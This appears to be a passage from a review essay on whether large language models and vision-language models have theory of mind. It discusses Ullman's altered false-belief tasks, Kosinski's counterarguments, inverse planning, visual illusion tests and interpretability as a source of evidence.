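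Putting a scene into words creates further difficulties. A child watching a puppet show can decide what to look at, but a reader assumes that every sentence is there for a reason. If a story says that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may suspect that Sam has to rely on the label. The three also point to a story in which a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled, which is already a judgment about the label.

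The 2023 rule that a failure counts for more than a high average still holds, but only after a control has shown that the model can cope with the test's auxiliary demands. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also want researchers to measure how people do instead of assuming that they would score perfectly. As models improve, the tests they fail will become more complicated, and the auxiliary demands will grow too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman make an exception for products that could harm their users, where a developer may reasonably want the model to succeed however complicated the situation is. The human errors weaken the case against the models, but they note that the models still did significantly worse than people on the altered tasks.

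### How newer models do

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tried Ullman's changes on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. These are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ullman's own stories might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote a new one for each change. They gave full marks only for a right answer with sound reasoning.

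The models passed most of the tests that GPT-3.5 had failed. Excluding the prompts about see-through containers and an object on top of a container, Claude got full marks on all ten remaining prompts, R1 and Grok got 90% of the marks, and GPT-5 got 85%. With its reasoning turned off, Claude got 70%. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer to toys.

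On the two changes left aside, GPT-5 got half marks for the see-through containers, and every other score was zero. People also had trouble with these two kinds of change in 2024. The story with the object on top is also harder to judge than Ullman's version. Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The new story omits Ullman's sentence saying that the character looks around, so "the chest" is a defensible answer for the moment Adu walks in. But Claude's reasoning summary includes nothing about what Adu would see. It describes the story as "a classic false belief task" and gives the classic answer. Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5 tended to do the same.

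De Haan and colleagues interpret the improvement as greater robustness in finding the right answer, not as a new form of reasoning about minds. They argue that the older models may have had the necessary skills all along but failed because of odd prompts. Yet Ullman found this robustness missing in 2023, when he wrote that a real multiplication algorithm should still work after simple changes to the numbers. By his criterion, the newer models came closer to having theory of mind. The evidence is thin, with one story for each change and no human comparison, and the published scores leave out the question about the character who moved the object.

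In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list what each character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and then label every belief by features such as whether it is true and who has access to the information. If Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket without Bob seeing, for example, a model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The best score was 62% for listing beliefs, with penalties for omissions and wrong additions, and 86% for labelling them. The models had most trouble working out which facts each character knew. The 62% probably understates the models' ability, because a reasonable list may differ from the reference list, which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote.

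GPT-5 did much better in a test that required it to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model has to move objects between rooms and direct characters until one of them has a particular belief. A stored answer to the Sally–Anne test would be little use, because the model has to work backwards from a belief to the events that would cause it. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, GPT-5 solved about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, but it was less robust than people when the context varied. Both people and models had more difficulty bringing about a false belief than a true one.

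### Multiplication and the Mathematical Olympiad

On the Santa Fe Institute podcast in 2024, Ullman said that what LLMs had learned about multiplication was "some sort of fuzzy match, look up, nearest neighbors". He said they did well with numbers close to those in the training data but "crashed and burned" on something like 628 × 375. He suspected that their intuitive psychology worked much the same way. Melanie Mitchell added that some versions could solve any multiplication problem, but did so by writing a short Python program.

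*Understanding Large Language Models* reports that LLMs performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students with advanced problems in number theory, combinatorics, algebra and geometry. The organisers set new problems every year and ask for full proofs, so a stored list of answers would be little help. The review also describes AlphaProof, a reinforcement learning method that produced models able to reason at silver-medal level in formal mathematics, where a computer can check each step.

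A lookup table, even a fuzzy one, therefore no longer plausibly explains what systems built from LLMs can do in mathematics. This also weakens Ullman's view of social reasoning, because he extended that explanation from multiplication to psychology. If it fails in its clearest case, he needs separate evidence that it holds for reasoning about beliefs. He did allow for exceptions, adding that "it might be for some situations, it's different".

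Success at the Olympiad doesn't show that a model understands people, or even that it multiplies as people do when it has no program to help. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can reject any wrong step, so developers can reward a model in training for answers that a program has checked. Most social situations have no such check, since no program can establish what a friend meant by a remark. Simple beliefs about where things are may be an exception, because a program can track what each character in a simulated house has seen. Developers could then reward a model for correctly predicting where Sally will look, much as they reward it for a correct proof.

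## What human psychology tests can and cannot show about a machine

Kosinski argued in 2023 that if a model passed every false-belief task anyone could write, psychologists would have to either credit it with theory of mind or doubt that the tests measure theory of mind in children. On the second view, children might be relying on the same regularities in language as the model.

Ullman first answered that the choice hadn't arisen, because GPT-3.5 failed his altered tasks. But he expected later models to pass, so he argued that psychologists wouldn't have to choose even then.

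### Ullman's way out

People ordinarily judge minds both by what someone says and by what probably produced the words. Ullman gives the example of a recording that tells people to "have a nice day" whenever a sensor detects them. Ignoring it isn't rude, as it would be if a person had said the same thing. He cites the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which argues that behaviour alone does not make something intelligent. Block imagined a machine that could talk as well as a person without working anything out, because it stored a sensible reply for every turn a conversation of limited length could take.

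The same test can be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about an LLM, because the two probably reach right answers in different ways. Children receive orders of magnitude less input than LLMs, and Ullman thinks there is reason to believe that children and LLMs are built differently. A four-year-old who has never heard a Sally–Anne story cannot be matching it to hundreds of others, so reasoning about Sally's belief is a good explanation of a right answer. An LLM may have seen hundreds of these stories and could be matching the new one to them.

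*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* illustrates this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal touches its own forehead rather than the reflection, that suggests it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its sensory field. The robot would pass, but the engineer could not conclude from this that either the robot recognises itself or the test is invalid for people.

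The robot is a possibility that Kosinski left out, but we can learn little about LLMs from it. We know the robot's rule because the engineer wrote it, but nobody wrote the rules an LLM follows, and training may have produced something better. A simple change to the test would also reveal the robot's rule, because the robot would touch its forehead when it saw a red dot on a wall. Newer models get most of Ullman's altered tasks right, so a rule that crude cannot explain their answers.

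Kosinski also answers the point about input in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, where he says that exposure to similar stories is central to his argument, because children too seem to develop theory of mind through stories and situations in which people have different beliefs. A model trained on so much text could have found a shortcut, but the amount of text doesn't prove that it did.

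### Turing's objection

Kosinski also appeals to Alan Turing and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can tell whether another person or a computer thinks only by observing their behaviour. Turing remarked that instead of arguing about this we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". It seems unfair to withhold that convention from a machine that behaves as we do.

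But we adopt it for people partly because we know they have brains and childhoods like ours. Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, arguing that the known mechanism of an LLM, statistical optimisation of token prediction, already sufficiently explains its behaviour. This conclusion is premature, because a model could predict words in many ways, including by keeping track of what characters believe. Ullman needs only the weaker claim that the process matters and that a model's may differ from ours.

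Kosinski's other argument starts from John Searle's Chinese Room, in which an English speaker answers Chinese messages by following instructions, without understanding a word. Kosinski agrees that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but he thinks the room resembles a single neuron more than a whole network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. The replica should still understand Chinese, though none of the operators do. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere between one room and the complete replica, and leaves readers to decide whether LLMs have reached that point.

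Ullman can accept all of this, since he believes that silicon could support any human mental ability. But the replica reproduces what each neuron does, so it reaches its answers the same way the original speaker does, while training an LLM reproduces only the text that people wrote. The thought experiment is a good reason to credit a machine with human mental abilities if it shares our process, and Ullman would do so for the same reason.

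Kosinski adds, following Turing, that it is largely meaningless in practice to distinguish between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it. That is probably right in familiar situations, but how a model produces its behavior matters more in unfamiliar ones. Muchovej and colleagues argue that if a model had theory of mind, we could be more confident in its social judgments far outside its training data.

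### Matching answers and matching processes

Hu, Sosa and Ullman attribute much of the dispute to disagreement about what it means to "have" theory of mind. In their notation, an observer sees an action, A, and uses some process, f, to infer the mental state behind it, M. If Sally walks to the basket, for example, the observer infers that she believes the marble is there. A model given the same A uses its own process, f′, to produce its own answer, M′.

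Under behaviour-matching (M = M′), a model passes if it gives the answers people give. Computation-matching (f = f′) also requires the model to reach those answers by the same kind of process. Some researchers also require that process to be a theory of how mental states cause actions, which people run in reverse to infer mental states from actions.

The three think this explains why studies seem to contradict one another. Most of the positive findings, including GPT-4's 75% on Kosinski's tasks, show that a model's answers match people's. The negative findings can also be correct, because most of them come from tasks that researchers altered to reveal a different process.

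This explains only part of the conflict, because an altered task still compares a model's answers with people's. When GPT-3.5 answered that Sam believed a transparent bag of popcorn held chocolate, it also failed to match human behaviour. The two sides also disagree about which stories a fair test should include.

Matching human behaviour is evidence that a machine also matches the underlying process. The evidence is stronger when the tests are more varied, because a shortcut becomes harder to believe in as the range of successful predictions grows. Kosinski makes a stronger claim. PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025) quotes him as saying that behaviour comes from psychological processes, so predicting it "necessitates modeling those underlying processes". That is too strong, since a lookup table can predict behaviour without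 modelling anything.

### What process do people use?

Checking whether f = f′ requires knowing f. The candidate Ullman has favoured is inverse planning, which starts from the assumption that people try to get what they want, given what they believe, without unnecessary effort. An observer who expects this can reason backwards from an action using Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

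Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. A closed box is beside him and a covered basket is 50 steps away, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that he would do this 90% of the time if he believed the box held only oranges, but 5% of the time if he believed it held apples. An observer who first thought the two beliefs equally likely should now be about 95% sure that Jason believes the box holds only oranges (90 / (90 + 5)).

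Psychologists disagree about whether people use a theory to work out others' mental states. Some think we imagine ourselves in the other person's position and see what we would decide. Others think we go directly from visible cues, such as the way something moves, to a mental state. Hu, Sosa and Ullman do not say which account is right. If people often go directly from cues to mental states, a model that matches patterns may be more human-like than Ullman supposes. People may also use several methods. Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge that people sometimes use a lookup table even for multiplication, and most adults do remember 7 × 8 without working it out.

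Researchers can still design tests around a proposed process. With the AGENT benchmark, which the three recommend, they might train a model on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on a character who goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The model would predict the shorter route if it had learned that people avoid needless effort, but not if it had learned only about bridges.

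### Pictures that only look like illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tried to infer how a model processes pictures from the mistakes it makes with them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A machine that makes the same mistake may be processing the picture much as we do, or it may have read about the illusion. Ullman therefore drew what he called illusion-illusions, which resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. In one, the lines with arrowheads differ greatly in length. Another is based on the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, but shows an ordinary duck.

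He used ten illusions, with an illusion-illusion for each and a simple control picture for all but one. He showed all the pictures to eight vision language models, which take both images and text. He asked a plain question, such as which line was longer, then repeated it with "In the following visual illusion" in front. For a real illusion, he gave a model credit for reporting what people see or for explaining the trick. For the other pictures, it had to report what was there.

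GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. With the added words, they did so for all or nearly all of them. They also reported illusions in some of the controls. The other five models did poorly on all three kinds of picture, often no better than a model that always gave the same answer.

Ullman concluded that the leading models were probably matching each picture to similar ones from training. Answers to the plain question are better evidence for this than answers to the question with added words, because those words were false and a cooperative person might have believed them too. He also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would get everything right. He admitted that someone who knew the famous checkerboard shadow picture might glance at his version and say the squares were equally bright, but thought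 they would correct themselves on a closer look.

Later models made similar mistakes. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered questions about fake illusions using what they had learned about the real ones. In one example, a model wrongly said that two circles of different sizes were the same size, because the two circles in the real Ebbinghaus illusion are equal and only look different because of the circles around them.

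Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They altered each picture so that the right answer changed, and made matching pictures without the pattern that causes the illusion. To get credit, a model had to answer correctly both when asked whether two things were the same and when asked whether they were different. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Pictures | Original | Altered |
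|---|---|---|
| All illusions | 92% | 4% |
| Same pictures without the illusion pattern | 97% | 52% |
| Size illusions only | 98% | 2% |
| Size illusions, told to judge only by sight | 14% | 66% |
| Size pictures without the pattern, told to judge only by sight | 100% | 65% |

The drop from 97% to 52% shows that GPT-5 had trouble seeing some of the differences even without an illusion. The much larger drop with the illusion pattern suggests that it was also recalling the famous answer. When told to judge only by sight, it did far better on the altered size illusions and far worse on the originals, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a switch from recalling to looking. But a person told to go only by what they see might also say that the lines in the original Müller-Lyer figure differ. Other models failed differently, including some of the Qwen models, which seemed to have trouble with the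 visual comparison itself.

The most recent results are more favourable to the models. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked what was physically true, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. In drawings without the misleading pattern, it detected real 10% differences at least 99% of the time. When Watanabe reversed the pattern so that the illusion should favour the other side, the answers about how the picture looked tended to switch sides too.

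However, both models reported some illusions where there were none. The Kanizsa figure has notched discs that seem to form a triangle. When the notches face outwards there is no triangle, but the models reported one 90–100% of the time. They also reported moving or shimmering in versions of two motion illusions that lacked the effect. The models apparently still based some answers on recognising the figure, though far fewer than Ullman's results would suggest. Watanabe tested no people, and could not tell whether the models processed the other illusions as people do or had learned how people describe them.

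### Looking for a causal model of minds

In their study of GPT-4o, Muchovej and colleagues reasoned that any real theory of mind, human-like or not, should be coherent, apply to different situations, and support reasoning from beliefs to actions and back.

Their test of coherence used the room with Jason, the box and the basket. They varied what each container held, what he believed it held and which fruit he liked, making 243 combinations, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to his opening each container. Its answers agreed best with a rule-based model that took account of beliefs, desires and effort. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it sounds, because the rule-based model chose the nearby box 85% of the time. Still, GPT-4o agreed with that model more than with a rule that always chose the box.

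They then moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about their genres and likes some genres more than others. Every combination in the room problem has a counterpart at the festival, so a general theory should produce similar answers in both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, GPT-4o's predictions of actions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs and 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

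To test whether GPT-4o could reason both from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states, researchers took its predictions of what people would do and used Bayes' rule to calculate which mental states it should infer from an action. Its actual inferences did not match the calculated ones. In a more lenient test, GPT-4o often failed to predict an action from the mental state it had inferred to explain that action.

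This tests the process more directly than counting right answers to Sally–Anne stories, because a model can fail by contradicting itself even if each answer sounds reasonable. But Muchovej and colleagues expected near-perfect scores without giving the tasks to people. Someone with a good theory of mind might treat waiting for a film differently from walking 50 steps, and so give different answers in the two settings. They also tested only one model, though they expected other LLMs to do similarly and accepted that later ones might develop a theory of mind.

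### Better tests and a look inside

To deal with training away and auxiliary demands, Hu, Sosa and Ullman want researchers to test frozen and preferably open models, state what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, and measure how people do on it. With open models, researchers could also study how the ability to reason about minds arises. They could train one model on text containing words such as "know" and "believe" and another on text without them, then compare how well each does.

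As an example of an auxiliary demand, Kosinski cites underprivileged children who failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. Ullman's illusion study, finished two months before this advice appeared, had useful controls but no human participants. He also noted that its three leading models were still changing.

No single test is likely to be enough. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), replying to Kosinski in the letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations one by one until several kinds of evidence agree, as researchers do when studying animals. They also want tasks whose whole pattern differs from that of published ones.

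Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs from its internal activity, could supply another kind of evidence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman welcome it, and cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues that found information about true and false beliefs in the numbers LLMs use to represent text. Researchers could use inverse planning to decide what else to look for, such as separate representations of beliefs, desires and goals. If they found these, they would still need to change them and see whether the model's predictions changed too, because a model could carry information about Sally's belief without using it to predict where she will look.

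The three nevertheless call interpretability "not a cure-all", because researchers must first decide what would count as theory of mind. Suppose researchers found that a model recalls stored answers for familiar stories and works out beliefs step by step only for strange ones. Someone who requires a general theory might say the model has theory of mind only some of the time. Someone else could reply that people do the same, and looking further inside the model would not settle the disagreement.
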